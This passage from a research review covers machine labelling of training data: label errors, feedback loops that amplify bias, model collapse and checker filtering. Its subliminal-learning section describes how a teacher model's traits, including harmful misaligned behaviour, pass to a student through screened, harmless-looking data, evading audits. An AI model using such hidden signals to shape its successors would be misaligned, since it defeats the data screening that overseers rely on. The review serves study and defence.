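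The classifier trained on machine labels scored slightly lower than the one trained on expert labels in the first test, which favoured expert labels because the training and test sentences came from the same dataset. It scored higher in the second test, but this is weak evidence of quality, since only about 17% of the sentences that either classifier flagged as biased were labelled biased in the dataset. Horych and colleagues attribute this partly to a mismatch in categories. The second dataset also marks sentences that are biased in their choice of information, which the researchers counted as unbiased but both classifiers often flagged.

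Further tests found a different weakness in each classifier. When the researchers inserted loaded adjectives and adverbs into neutral sentences, the classifier trained on machine labels correctly changed its answer to "biased" 66% of the time, compared with 41% for the one trained on expert labels. But when they replaced one minority group with another, which should have made no difference, the classifier trained on machine labels kept its answer 85% of the time, compared with 90% for the other.

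### Why the two experiments differ

Class balance probably explains some of the difference. The choice of trained model does not, because both teams used the same version of RoBERTa. Half of the machine labels in the news-bias dataset were "biased", and machine labels also worked well on the evenly split film reviews. In Lu and Smith's experiment, the 7-billion model's labels lowered F1 most on datasets with rare classes. Yet the 3-billion model's labels lowered accuracy by 30 points on the product categories, which were only slightly uneven, so a balanced dataset does not prevent large losses when the labelling model is bad at the task.

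The labelling methods also differed. Horych and colleagues picked models that had done well on this task, showed them relevant examples and combined their votes. For their main results, Lu and Smith used one model and three examples. Their second remedy suggests that inconsistent labels, which voting can help correct, caused much of the damage in their experiment.

The comparisons also had different aims. Lu and Smith tested whether a machine label is as good as a human one, item for item. Horych and colleagues mainly tested whether 34,000 machine labels could replace 3,000 expert labels. Training on only 3,000 machine labels gave a score of 0.638 in the first test, clearly below the 0.678 for expert labels. Their method also still needed the expert labels, because they had used the same expert-labelled sentences to choose the labelling models.

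Finally, Horych and colleagues trained each classifier only once, so they couldn't tell whether its predictions would change from run to run. A lead of 0.023 over the labelling models' vote could be partly luck. The two studies differ in all these ways at once, and neither can show how much each difference contributed.

*Two Wrongs, No Right*, a study of machine labels for political discussion, found a bias shared by three labelling models, which a vote among them would not remove. All three labelled too many posts about abortion as neutral, and their estimates of the share expressing opposition were 24 to 40 percentage points too low. The researchers tried four prompt wordings, and none worked for every model.

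### Traits that pass through harmless-looking data

All the damage described so far comes from wrong labels, but a model can also pick up a trait from training data in which a reader would find no fault. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) discovered and named this effect in *Subliminal Learning*. *Nature* published their work in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

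In the main experiment, the researchers gave a model a *system prompt*, an instruction placed before every conversation, saying that it loved owls. They asked this model, the *teacher*, to continue lists of numbers, and used a program to discard every answer that contained anything else. Next, they *fine-tuned* (further trained) a fresh copy of the original model, the *student*, on the remaining lists. The student never saw the instruction about owls. The researchers then asked it questions such as "What's your favorite animal?"

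The student named owls far more often than before. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mentioned their teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite. The effect also occurred when the teacher wrote code or worked through mathematics problems. When researchers had trained the teacher to behave harmfully, the student began to give harmful answers too, even after a filter had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

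Cloud and colleagues could not reliably detect the traits in the data, either by reading many examples or by asking language models to find them. The signal seemed to be specific to each model. Training on numbers from GPT-4.1 nano changed another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did influence each other, probably because OpenAI had built both from the same earlier version.

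A theorem in the paper helps explain why a shared starting point matters. Suppose the teacher's weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, are the student's weights plus a small change d. Let J be a table of how strongly each output responds to each weight. On any input, the two models' outputs then differ by about Jd. If training penalises the square of that difference, one small step changes the student's weights by a positive multiple of JᵀJd. The part of this step that points in the direction of d is proportional to:

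dᵀJᵀJd = |Jd|²

A square cannot be negative, so the step never takes the student away from the teacher, whatever the input was about. A student that started from different weights would have a different J, and the argument would fail.

The theorem applies to a teacher whose weights have changed, but the owl-loving teacher had only a different prompt. To connect the two cases, *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) cites research finding that a system prompt has nearly the same effect as adding a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal activations, and that the student learns to add something similar during training.

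### Paraphrases that keep their meaning

Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, tested ordinary sentences instead of lists of random numbers, which are unusual training data. They told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved a certain animal, then had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects, such as how microscopes work. Another model scored how faithful each paraphrase was, and the researchers kept only those above 0.95 out of 1. They also removed any that contained words connected with the animal.

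They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-4.1 nano on these paraphrases and another on paraphrases from a model with no favourite animal. When the first copy's paraphrases came from a model whose favourite animal was the dolphin, it named dolphins 19 percentage points more often than the second copy did. The difference was 11 points for eagles, only 2 or 3 points for elephants and wolves, and not statistically significant for owls.

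The effect persisted even when the sentences insulted the animal. When a teacher model that preferred dolphins paraphrased claims like "dolphins are vicious bullies", the student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18 points. When a teacher without a favourite paraphrased the same insults, the student's preference did not change significantly, so frequent mentions of dolphins were not enough to cause the rise.

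Two models checked whether the paraphrases were faithful, and the researchers found that fewer than 0.5% of the sentences clearly softened or reversed the insults. No people checked the paraphrases, so slight changes of meaning could have gone unnoticed. Anthropic reported a related finding in October 2026. In a stress test, training data that had passed safety screening still made a small model misaligned.

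### The dispute over LoRA

In June 2026, Nief, Fu and colleagues argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect was a quirk of one training method. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. The addition's *rank* limits how many independent ways it can alter each layer's weights. *Full fine-tuning* adjusts all the original weights.

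Nief and colleagues trained students based on Qwen2.5 on 10,000 lists of numbers. The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks (8 for cats and 64 for eagles) and weak at very low and very high ranks. It disappeared with full fine-tuning.

Subliminal learning also depended on the prompt. One student model, trained on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, gave wolf answers 50% of the time with the system prompt used in training. This fell to 20% with a prompt that called the model ChatGPT, and to 13% with no system prompt. The baseline was 9%. Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning was too fragile to pass on traits reliably.

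Five months later, *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) overturned the part of this argument that concerned LoRA. The earlier comparison had used the same *learning rate*, which sets the size of each training step, for every rank, but low ranks need larger steps. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, the effect was strongest at the lowest ranks and weakened steadily as the rank rose.

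Full fine-tuning mainly needed more data to transfer the teacher's preference. With 25,800 lists of numbers from a teacher that preferred cats, a fully fine-tuned student named cats 3% of the time, compared with 87% for a student trained with LoRA at rank 1. With 500,000 lists, the fully fine-tuned student also acquired a strong preference for cats. Repeating a small dataset was much less effective than adding new examples.

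Feng and colleagues suggest that the preference is a simple change to the model. Restricting training, or using a dataset too large to memorise, favours simple changes over memorising examples. Whatever the explanation, the result is a problem for users of machine-made data, because large datasets and low-rank training are both common.

Transfer still depends on the prompt and largely on a shared base model, though Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between different base models. The traits in these experiments are also simple. Amjith and colleagues found that a student sometimes picks up the topic without the attitude. Students whose teacher hated cats named a cat as an animal they loved 39% of the time, compared with 42% for students whose teacher loved cats and 8% for the original model.

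### Hidden traits and label audits

In most of these experiments, the teacher wrote the training text. A labelling model usually only chooses among fixed options, which leaves far less room for a hidden signal, but two studies suggest that its choices can still carry one. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) found that a judge model's preference for an animal could pass to a student through the judge's choices between pieces of the student's own writing, though the effect was uneven across animals. The method isolated this preference from the judge's other preferences, which ordinary preference labelling would not do.

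In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) kept the judge's other preferences in its scores and still detected the effect in 17 of 48 settings. They detected only small changes, and none when the judge came from a different model family.

An audit that compares labels with reference labels could miss traces of the labelling model's traits. When two answers are about equally good, a reviewer would have no reason to reject either choice, but thousands of these choices could still consistently favour one kind of answer. The risk is lower when each item has one clear answer, because a correct label is the same whichever model assigned it. Only errors and ambiguous items could then reflect the labelling model's traits.

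The concern is therefore greatest when a company trains a model on answer rankings or text produced by another model built from the same base. It is much smaller in the two classifier experiments, where the labelling models and RoBERTa did not share a base. For those classifiers, ordinary wrong labels are the more serious problem.

When the teacher and student share a base model, checking the data is not enough. Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking where the data came from and testing the model that produced it for unwanted traits. The trained model needs testing too, but a narrow test can miss the effect. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026), a teacher that favoured emerald made its student lean more towards green than towards emerald. A trait other than the teacher's own gained the most in 678 of 900 evaluations. Feng and colleagues found that many students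 answered "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal in one word, yet mentioned their teacher's animal when writing about everyday subjects.

It may also be possible to find a trait in the trained model's weights. Amjith and colleagues ranked 12,688 English words by how closely each matched the changes that training had made to a student's weights. The teacher's trait came first for 24 of 30 students and in the top ten for all of them. Most of the misses were near synonyms, such as "kitten" for a cat-loving teacher. The method requires the weights from before and after training, but not the training data. The researchers tested it only on concepts that a word or short phrase can name, and a tendency to excuse a certain kind of safety fault might not match any word on the list.

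## How label bias grows over repeated rounds

When a trained model labels the next batch of data, the model trained on that batch learns the first model's mistakes as well as those in the original labels. After several rounds, a small bias can become a large one. This happens only if later labels depend on earlier training, as they do when the manufacturer's own classifier takes over the labelling. If the same outside model labels every batch, the share of wrong labels should stay about the same.

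### A model that labels its successor's training data

Taori and Hashimoto (2023), in *Data Feedback Loops*, studied the following procedure:

1. Train a first model on items with human labels.
2. Collect m new items and have people label them.
3. Collect k more items and have the current model label them.
4. Add both groups to all the earlier data, train a new model, and go back to step 2.

The procedure models photo tagging on the internet. Some users tag their photos by hand, others accept a model's suggestions, and developers later collect all the tags without knowing which are which. The procedure also fits a company whose classifier labels most of its next training set.

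To show how a bias can grow, Taori and Hashimoto imagined a set of photographs of female healthcare workers. Two thirds of the women are nurses and one third are doctors, but the pictures don't show which are which. A model that always chooses the most likely label will label every new woman a nurse. If it labels as many photographs as the dataset already contains, the share labelled "nurse" rises from 67% to (67% + 100%) / 2 = 83%. Doubling the dataset again in the same way would raise it to 92%.

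The model could instead *sample* its labels, calling a random two thirds of the women nurses and the rest doctors. The share of nurses would then stay at 67%, but only (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 56% of the labels would be right, compared with 67% if the model always answered "nurse". The rule that labels individual photographs more accurately therefore distorts the dataset more. Soft labels would avoid this trade-off, because labeling each woman 67% nurse and 33% doctor keeps the proportions without random guessing.

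### A limit on the bias

Taori and Hashimoto track one statistic, such as the share of items labelled "nurse". A model's *faithfulness error* is the difference between this statistic in its predictions and in its training labels. In the first round of the example, the error is 33 percentage points for the model that always answers "nurse" and zero for the model that samples.

Suppose the faithfulness error never exceeds δ, however someone has labelled the inputs. Taori and Hashimoto proved that the model's bias, measured against human labels, then stays within this limit in every round:

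bias ≤ [(m + k) / m] × δ

A short calculation shows where the limit comes from. Let b be the bias already in the training labels. A model trained on them has a bias of at most b + δ. In the next batch, the human labels add no bias and the model supplies a fraction k / (m + k) of the labels, so the batch's bias is at most [k / (m + k)] × (b + δ). The bias in the dataset can keep growing until the new batches are no more biased than the old data:

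b = [k / (m + k)] × (b + δ), which gives b = (k / m) × δ

The model trained on that dataset can add another δ, for a total of [(m + k) / m] × δ.

The multiplier is 2 if people label half of each batch and 5 if they label a fifth. With 1,000 human labels and 99,000 machine labels a round, the manufacturer's multiplier is 100. Suppose the share of messages its classifier labels "fault" is 0.1 percentage points higher than the share in its training labels. The limit on the eventual bias is then 10 percentage points, so the share of messages labelled "fault" could in principle rise from 1% to 11%. If people stop labelling altogether, m is zero and there is no limit.

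### Why the limit is not a forecast

The actual bias can stay far below the limit, partly because old labels slow its growth. Taori and Hashimoto give a longer formula that includes the number of rounds. The table shows its results for the manufacturer, assuming it starts with 1,000 human labels and δ stays constant. The last column shows the results of the same reasoning for a company that trains only on the newest batch.

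| Rounds | Multiplier if the company keeps old labels | Multiplier if it discards them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 3.9 | 10.5 |
| 100 | 6.0 | 63.8 |
| No end | 100 | 100 |

After 100 rounds, a manufacturer that kept its old labels would have about ten million of them, and its multiplier would be only 6. By then, each new batch would be about 1% of the dataset, too small to change it much.

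The faithfulness error also tends to shrink as the training set grows, but the formula does not account for this. Errors from different rounds can partly cancel, but the proof assumes that they all add up.

The limit could also be too low for other reasons. The proof requires the mix of inputs and the way people label them to stay the same. A new product with a new kind of fault would break that assumption, and so would staff who copied the classifier's suggestions. The limit applies to the average over many repetitions of the whole process, so a single run could exceed it. Developers also don't know the worst possible faithfulness error. Taori and Hashimoto estimated it from the first model alone, which can understate it.

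The procedure also adds every machine label to the training set unchecked. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* that retraining on checked data can improve a model at first but then draws it towards the checker's beliefs.

### Dogs, gender and quotation marks

Taori and Hashimoto tested the procedure on three tasks. In each, they retrained the model every round and compared the bias with the calculated limit.

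The first task was to classify small images, half of which showed dogs. The training set started with 50,000 images and grew by 5,000 a round. After about 90 rounds, the share of images that the model called dogs had risen by only 0.8 percentage points when the model supplied 80% of the new labels, and by 0.3 points when it supplied half. Accuracy improved by 1.6 and 2.4 points respectively, because the training set had grown tenfold, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the growing bias.

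The bias was much smaller than the nurse example might suggest, given that this model chose the most likely label for every image. Taori and Hashimoto explain this stability with earlier research on classifiers that fit their training data almost perfectly. When such classifiers cannot tell a group of items apart, their predictions for the group tend to reproduce the mix of labels in the training data, much as sampling would. In another test, the researchers trained each new model on only 50,000 images drawn from the growing dataset, so that the faithfulness error would not shrink. The bias grew more and came closer to the limit.

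The second task was to label what was happening in a photograph and who was taking part. Earlier research had found that 67% of the cooking photographs in this dataset showed women, but that a model trained on it labelled 84% of them as female. Taori and Hashimoto selected all the activities with a female majority. Women made up 70% of the people in these activities, but the first model already labelled 90% as female, a faithfulness error of 20 points. With a multiplier of 2 or 5, the upper limit on the female share exceeded 100%, so it did not rule out any result.

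After 16 rounds, the model labelled 97% of the people as female when it had supplied 80% of the new labels, and 95% when it had supplied half. More human labelling therefore made little difference to a model that started with such a large error. For activities with a male majority, the model predicted male more often. An audit that tracked only the overall share of women could miss both changes, because one raises that share and the other lowers it.

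In the third task, GPT-2, a small language model, completed sentences from the web, some of them toxic. The data started with 20,000 completions written by people, and each round added 1,000 more by people and 4,000 by the model. One version of the model sampled its words, and another used *beam search*, which looks for a highly probable completion.

A separate classifier rated 23% of the human completions toxic, compared with 14.5% of those by the first models. By the end, the rate was still 14.5% for the version that used sampling, but it had fallen to 11.5% for the version that used beam search. Feedback had moved the beam search version further from the human data, though this time most people would welcome the change.

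Beam search also produced repetitive text full of quotation marks. The average number of quotation marks per completion rose from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search and from 0.4 to 0.6 with sampling. The human text averaged 0.1. The beam search results exceeded the calculated limit. Taori and Hashimoto had expected that this might happen, because they had no reason to think beam search would keep the faithfulness error small.

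They reduced the problem by training the beam-search model for five times as long, until it fitted its training data very closely. The final average was then 0.8 quotation marks. However, as in the nurse example, greater stability reduced quality. The completions were less coherent, and the share of five-word sequences copied from the training data rose from 11% to 25%.

### Model collapse

*Model collapse* is a related problem in which generative models degrade when trained on earlier models' output. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes two stages. In early collapse, a model loses information about rare cases. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety.

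Chance alone can cause the early stage. Suppose one customer message in 1,000 concerns a certain fault, and each model writes 1,000 messages to train the next. Even a model that reproduces this rate exactly has a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of writing no messages about the fault, which would leave the next model with no examples of it to learn from.

Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They trained it on Wikipedia articles, had it write a replacement dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. Later models predicted real Wikipedia text less well, and some of their output was text the first model would never have produced. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, performance fell only slightly. They generated the text with beam search, which favours probable text, so this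 may have caused some of the loss of variety.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) gave the main reply in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* They pointed out that most earlier experiments discarded the old data after each round, whereas in reality generated text joins the human text already on the internet. They compared the two approaches by training language models on a collection of simple children's stories. Every model got worse from round to round when generated stories replaced the old data, but the error stayed level or fell when they were added to it.

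Because the accumulated dataset was also larger, the researchers ran a control in which each new dataset was just as large but generated entirely by the latest model. Performance still declined, though more slowly, so keeping the original stories did matter. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written those "real" stories, so the experiment tested the effect of keeping the original data, not of keeping human writing.

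Accumulation worked less well for pictures of faces. The error still rose, though more slowly. The generated faces became less varied and no longer seemed to include details such as glasses.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also analysed a mathematical model that is closer to machine labelling than their experiments are. In each round, a linear model labels the same inputs with fresh random noise, and the next model learns from those labels. If new labels replace old ones, the error from the noise grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If labels accumulate, round i adds error proportional to 1/i². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65, so the total error has a limit however many rounds there are.

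That result covers random errors, because fitting a linear model to such data does not bias the model in any particular direction. Taori and Hashimoto also kept all the old data in their experiments, and their model still ended up labelling 97% of people as female. Keeping old data limits the growth of random error but does not stop models from adding the same systematic bias each round.

### The dispute in late 2026

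Much of the disagreement has been about what counts as collapse. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) identifies eight definitions across 28 papers. In one experiment with generated faces, the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran the experiment called this collapse because they counted any rise in error. Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the same result as evidence that accumulation prevents collapse, which they defined as error that grows without limit.

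Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that generated text on the internet is unlikely to make future models useless, but that some rare cases will be lost, though they could not say how many or how quickly. Schaeffer had also worked on the accumulation paper, so their verdict was not neutral. *Context Collapse* (2026) gives more weight to an opposing proof that even 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. Both results can hold, because a model can stop improving without getting worse from round to round.

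Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, studied a case closer to data collected from the web, where real and generated items are mixed and nobody can separate them. Their model repeatedly estimates the average and spread of a bell-shaped distribution from all the data so far. They proved that the estimates converge to the true values if a fixed share of each new batch is real, however small that share is. The share can even shrink towards zero if it shrinks slowly enough.

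If at least half of each batch is real, the estimated average improves about as fast as it would with real data alone. If the real share, h, is below one half, the average improves more slowly and can take a very long time to become accurate. In a model of this kind with equal batches, the squared error then falls roughly in proportion to t^(−2h), where t is the number of rounds. With the manufacturer's 1% of human labels, that is t^(−0.02), so halving the squared error would take 2⁵⁰ (about a quadrillion) times as many rounds.

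Most researchers now accept that keeping old data, or adding enough fresh real data, prevents complete collapse, and attention has moved to rare cases. For example, *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) tries to forecast the chance that a model's coverage of a rare kind of output will fall below a chosen level within a limited number of rounds.

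A labelling loop loses rare cases in a different way. Customers keep writing about unusual faults, so the messages stay in the manufacturer's data, but their correct labels can disappear. If a classifier always answers "no fault" when a message is ambiguous, its successors will be trained on fewer and fewer correctly labelled examples of subtle faults.

### Gender bias in generated biographies

*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin, August 2026) tested whether a social bias grows before a language model's general performance declines. The experiment used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model with half a billion parameters, and 27,752 short human-written biographies, with equal numbers from 28 professions.

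The model was first trained on the human biographies and then used to compare three training regimes. In the human-only regime, the model kept training on the same biographies. In the *iterative* regime, the latest model generated new biographies, but each round of training started again from an earlier model. In the *recursive* regime, the latest model trained further on biographies it had generated. In both the iterative and recursive regimes, each round's biographies replaced the previous round's.

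The researchers tried two ways of generating text. In the first, the model continued the opening 30 tokens (words or parts of words) of a real biography, so about half of the text was still human-written. In the second, they gave it three human-written examples and it wrote a whole biography.

To measure bias, they gave each model real biographies it had not seen and asked it to choose between the person's actual profession and a similar one, such as nurse or physician. For each profession, they subtracted the model's accuracy on women from its accuracy on men. They then squared these differences, averaged them and took the square root, so that gaps in opposite directions would not cancel.

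The gap was 13.2 percentage points after the initial training on human biographies. The table shows how it changed and the model's final score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The model's MMLU score started at 42.1%. The human-only regime ran for four more rounds and the others for five.

| Regime | Gap after one more round | Gap after the last round | Final MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
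| Human-only | 12.6 | 12.6 | 34.6% |
| Iterative, from real openings | 17.5 | 17.9 | 39.1% |
| Iterative, from examples | 16.4 | 18.9 | 37.3% |
| Recursive, from real openings | 15.8 | 19.4 | 32.1% |
| Recursive, from examples | 16.4 | 13.5 | 24.6% |

The gap grew in every regime except the human-only one, where it stayed between 11.3 and 12.6 points after the initial training. Repeated training alone therefore does not explain the wider gaps elsewhere. In the other four cases, the gap widened by 2.7 to 4.3 points in the first round, while the MMLU score fell by at most 1.6 points. This supports the claim that bias can grow before a problem is visible in general test scores.

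In some professions, the gap between how well the model recognised women and men changed much more than the average. In the recursive regime with real openings, the model was at first 9 points better at recognising female nurses than male ones, and 43 points better after five rounds. For attorneys, the gap in favour of men grew from 21 to 49 points.

The later rounds are harder to interpret. Proskurina and colleagues describe the recursive regime as the more harmful, and its final gaps were larger for biographies written from real openings. For those written from examples, though, the recursive regime's gap rose to 18.8 points and then fell almost to its starting value. By then the model's MMLU score was no better than guessing among four answers, and its accuracy on professions had fallen from 80% to 72%. The gap may therefore have shrunk because the model had become worse for everyone.

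Other measures of bias also gave conflicting results. In the recursive regime with real openings, the score on SoFA doubled from 0.51 to 1.02. SoFA tests how strongly gender affects the probability a model gives to stereotyped statements. On CrowS-Pairs, which measures how often a model gives a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to a nearly identical alternative, the figure rose from 58% to 61% after one round but ended at 56%.

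The researchers also emphasise that the models became better at predicting text while the bias grew. But they measured prediction on each round's own training data, so the improvement may only mean that generated biographies are easier to predict than human ones.

The study reports no range across repeated runs, and the gaps for some professions varied widely between rounds. In the recursive regime with real openings, the model was 21 points better at recognising female fashion models than male ones in one round, and 24 points better at recognising male ones in the next. The study also covers only one small language model, English biographies and gender. None of its regimes added generated biographies to the full human set, so it cannot show whether accumulation would have kept the gap from widening.

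## Filtering labels with an imperfect checker

Developers can have a checker accept or reject machine labels, then train only on the accepted ones. How well this works depends on φ, the share of correct labels the checker accepts, and ψ, the share of wrong labels it accepts. A perfect checker has φ = 1 and ψ = 0. If φ and ψ are equal, filtering shrinks the dataset without making it more accurate.

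Let p be the share of labels that are wrong before filtering. Out of all the labels, the checker accepts a share pψ that are wrong and a share (1 − p)φ that are correct. The share of wrong labels in the filtered dataset is therefore:

remaining error = pψ / [pψ + (1 − p)φ]

Suppose the manufacturer's checker accepts 90% of correct labels and 30% of wrong ones:

| | Before filtering | After filtering |
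|---|---|---|
| Correct "fault" labels | 980 | 882 |
| Wrong "fault" labels | 1,980 | 594 |
| Correct "no fault" labels | 97,020 | 87,318 |
| Wrong "no fault" labels | 20 | 6 |
| **Total** | 100,000 | 88,800 |

Filtering lowers the overall error rate from 2% to 0.7% (600 / 88,800), but 40% of the remaining "fault" labels are wrong (594 / 1,476).

The ratio of wrong labels to correct ones shows why. Filtering multiplies this ratio by ψ/φ, which here is one third. In the whole dataset, the ratio starts at 2 to 98, so filtering leaves fewer than one wrong label for every 100 correct ones. Among the "fault" labels, it starts at about 2 to 1, so filtering still leaves about two wrong labels for every three correct ones. To bring the error rate among "fault" labels down to 5%, a checker that accepts 90% of correct labels would have to reject almost 98% of wrong ones.

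An average acceptance rate can also hide the loss of unusual cases. Suppose 100 of the 980 correctly labelled fault reports describe the fault indirectly. If the checker accepts only 45 of these but 837 of the other 880, φ is still 90%, but the classifier loses more than half of its examples of indirect descriptions.

### How many wrong labels checkers accept

Language models are often much better at accepting good work than at rejecting bad work. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had 14 models check machine-written feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by school students. Human experts judged about 7.5% of the feedback invalid. Most models accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Because invalid feedback was rare, their overall accuracy still looked high.

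With φ = 0.96 and ψ = 0.75, filtering would reduce the error rate among the manufacturer's "fault" labels only from 67% to 61%. Combining checkers helped a little in Jain and colleagues' study. A majority vote of the 14 models caught 19% of the invalid feedback, and rejecting any item that at least four models objected to caught 31%.

A checker's ψ also depends on which model produced the labels. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) had Qwen2.5 models of several sizes solve school maths problems, then used GPT-4o mini to check the solutions without giving it the correct answers. It accepted 12% of the wrong answers from the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, and 55% of those from a model with 14 billion. The larger model made fewer mistakes, but its mistakes were harder for the checker to catch. A company that upgrades its labelling model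 should measure ψ again.

On harder problems, replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1, a stronger checker, cut the share of wrong answers accepted (ψ) from 42% to about 5%. However, GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong, which implies that it also rejected about 15% of the correct ones.

Developers can't discover ψ from the checker's own verdicts. In another experiment, Rajput and colleagues repeatedly retrained a model on corrections to the answers that the checker had rejected. The checker's estimate of the error rate in the system's final answers stayed near 3%, while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%. This was a single series of training runs, but chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

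### The threshold at which filtering fails

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, calculated how many wrong labels a filter can tolerate before the trained model fails. For a simple classifier with two equally common classes, they found a threshold:

p* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

The trained model matches the best possible classifier when the initial error rate p is below the threshold p*, and learns the opposite of the correct answers when p is above it.

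At the threshold, half of the accepted labels are wrong, so pψ = (1 − p)φ. Solving for p gives the formula above, φ / (φ + ψ). Without filtering, φ = ψ and the threshold is 50%, as it was for random errors. The manufacturer's checker raises it to 75%, and a perfect checker would raise it to 100%.

The manufacturer's overall error rate of 2% is far below the threshold, but the same reasoning applies to each kind of message separately. The labelling model marked 60% of the messages praising a barbecue's smoky flavour as faults. If φ is 0.9 and ψ is 0.3 for these messages, filtering cuts their error rate to 33%, and a classifier can learn the right label. But if the checker also tends to mistake smoky flavour for a fault, and accepts 80% of the wrong labels, the threshold for these messages falls to 53%. After filtering, 57% of their remaining labels are wrong, so the classifier learns to call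 them faults.

The sudden switch from perfect to useless depends on several simplifying assumptions. One is that training data is unlimited, so even a 50.1% majority of correct labels is enough. Another is that labelling errors behave like random noise and the checker judges each item independently. The last is that the two classes are equally common and the checker treats them alike, so both reach the threshold together.

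*Maximizing the Potential of Synthetic Data* (El Firdoussi, Seddik and colleagues, 2024) derives the same threshold for limited data, where training examples do not vastly outnumber the features the classifier uses. In the paper's example, φ is 0.8 and ψ is 0.3, so the threshold is 73%. With limited data, accuracy falls gradually to the level of guessing as the error rate rises towards the threshold.

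They also tested filtering on safety training for a chatbot. They started with 5,000 human comparisons of answers and gradually added 35,000 synthetic ones. Beforehand, they swapped the better and worse answers in 10% or 50% of the synthetic comparisons. A simulated checker with φ = 0.9 and ψ = 0.2 made the added data steadily more useful. With a checker that accepted half of everything, safety fell, and the extra data helped only in very large amounts.

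Feng and colleagues tested their theory on a task with more than two possible answers. They trained a model on 200,000 examples of a matrix calculation, had it answer up to 10 million new problems, and trained a second model on those answers. Without filtering, the second model was worse than the first, even with 50 times as much data. When a perfect checker filtered the answers, the second model was nearly twice as accurate as the first. It was also more accurate than the first when the checker accepted all the correct answers and at most about half of the wrong ones.

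### When stricter checking makes a model worse

Making a checker stricter can increase a retrained model's error, even when the checker measures exactly how wrong each answer is. Sheen and Zhou (2026) proved this in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* for a model that predicts numbers and a checker that accepts answers within a chosen distance of the truth. When retraining updated only some of the model's parameters, tightening the limit first reduced the error and then increased it.

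Strict checking leaves fewer examples to learn from. It can also skew the remaining examples toward inputs that the model already handles well. A developer who measures only the accuracy of the accepted labels would miss both effects.

### Repeated checking and retraining

The retraining loops in the previous section mostly had no filter, and some of the models deteriorated badly. Yi and colleagues analysed what happens when a checker filters the data in every round. They used *linear regression*, in which a model predicts a number by multiplying each feature of an item by a weight and adding the results. The procedure is:

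1. Estimate the weights from a small set of real data.
2. Use the current model to generate new answers, with some random variation.
3. Have a checker accept the answers that are close enough to what its own weights would predict.
4. Estimate new weights from the accepted answers alone, and go back to step 2.

The checker answers only yes or no and never reveals its weights. The model is nevertheless drawn towards them.

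A version with a single number shows why. Suppose the true average severity of the manufacturer's fault reports is 5, but a small human sample gives an estimate of 4.6. A program generates a very large number of scores around 4.6, with a standard deviation of 1. The checker believes that the average lies between 4 and 7, and rejects every score outside that range. More of the generated scores fall below 4 than above 7, so the average of the accepted scores is higher, at 5.03. Repeating the process gives:

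| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | No end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 4.60 | 5.03 | 5.25 | 5.36 | 5.42 | 5.50 |

The first round of filtering removes almost all of the error. Later rounds move the estimate past the true value to 5.5, the midpoint of the checker's range, where the checker rejects as many high scores as low ones. A narrower range with the same midpoint would bring the estimate to 5.5 in fewer rounds.

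The early gain comes from a trade between variance and bias. An estimate from a small sample is partly luck, and filtering pulls high and low estimates towards the same place, which reduces the effect of luck. Let n₀ be the number of real items, n₁ the number of accepted generated items, and v the variance of the accepted scores as a share of the original variance. If the checker's range is centred on the truth, the expected squared error, measured in units of the original variance, changes in one round from

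1/n₀ to approximately v²/n₀ + v/n₁

Filtering makes v less than 1, so the error falls if n₁ is large enough. For a checker that accepts only scores within one standard deviation of the truth, v is 0.29. With unlimited generated data, one round would cut the squared error by about 92%. If the checker's range is not centred on the truth, it adds a bias that more generated data can't remove.

The long-run result depends on the size of that bias. The model converges to the truth if the checker is unbiased. If the checker is slightly biased, the model improves at first, then stops improving or gets worse. A strongly biased checker can leave the model worse than it was at the start. Yi and colleagues proved that the model converges to the checker's weights if the number of accepted answers keeps growing from round to round. Their proof is for a process that discards old data, so the influence of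 the original human labels fades, and it doesn't apply when a company adds new human labels in every round.

### Handwritten digits and news summaries

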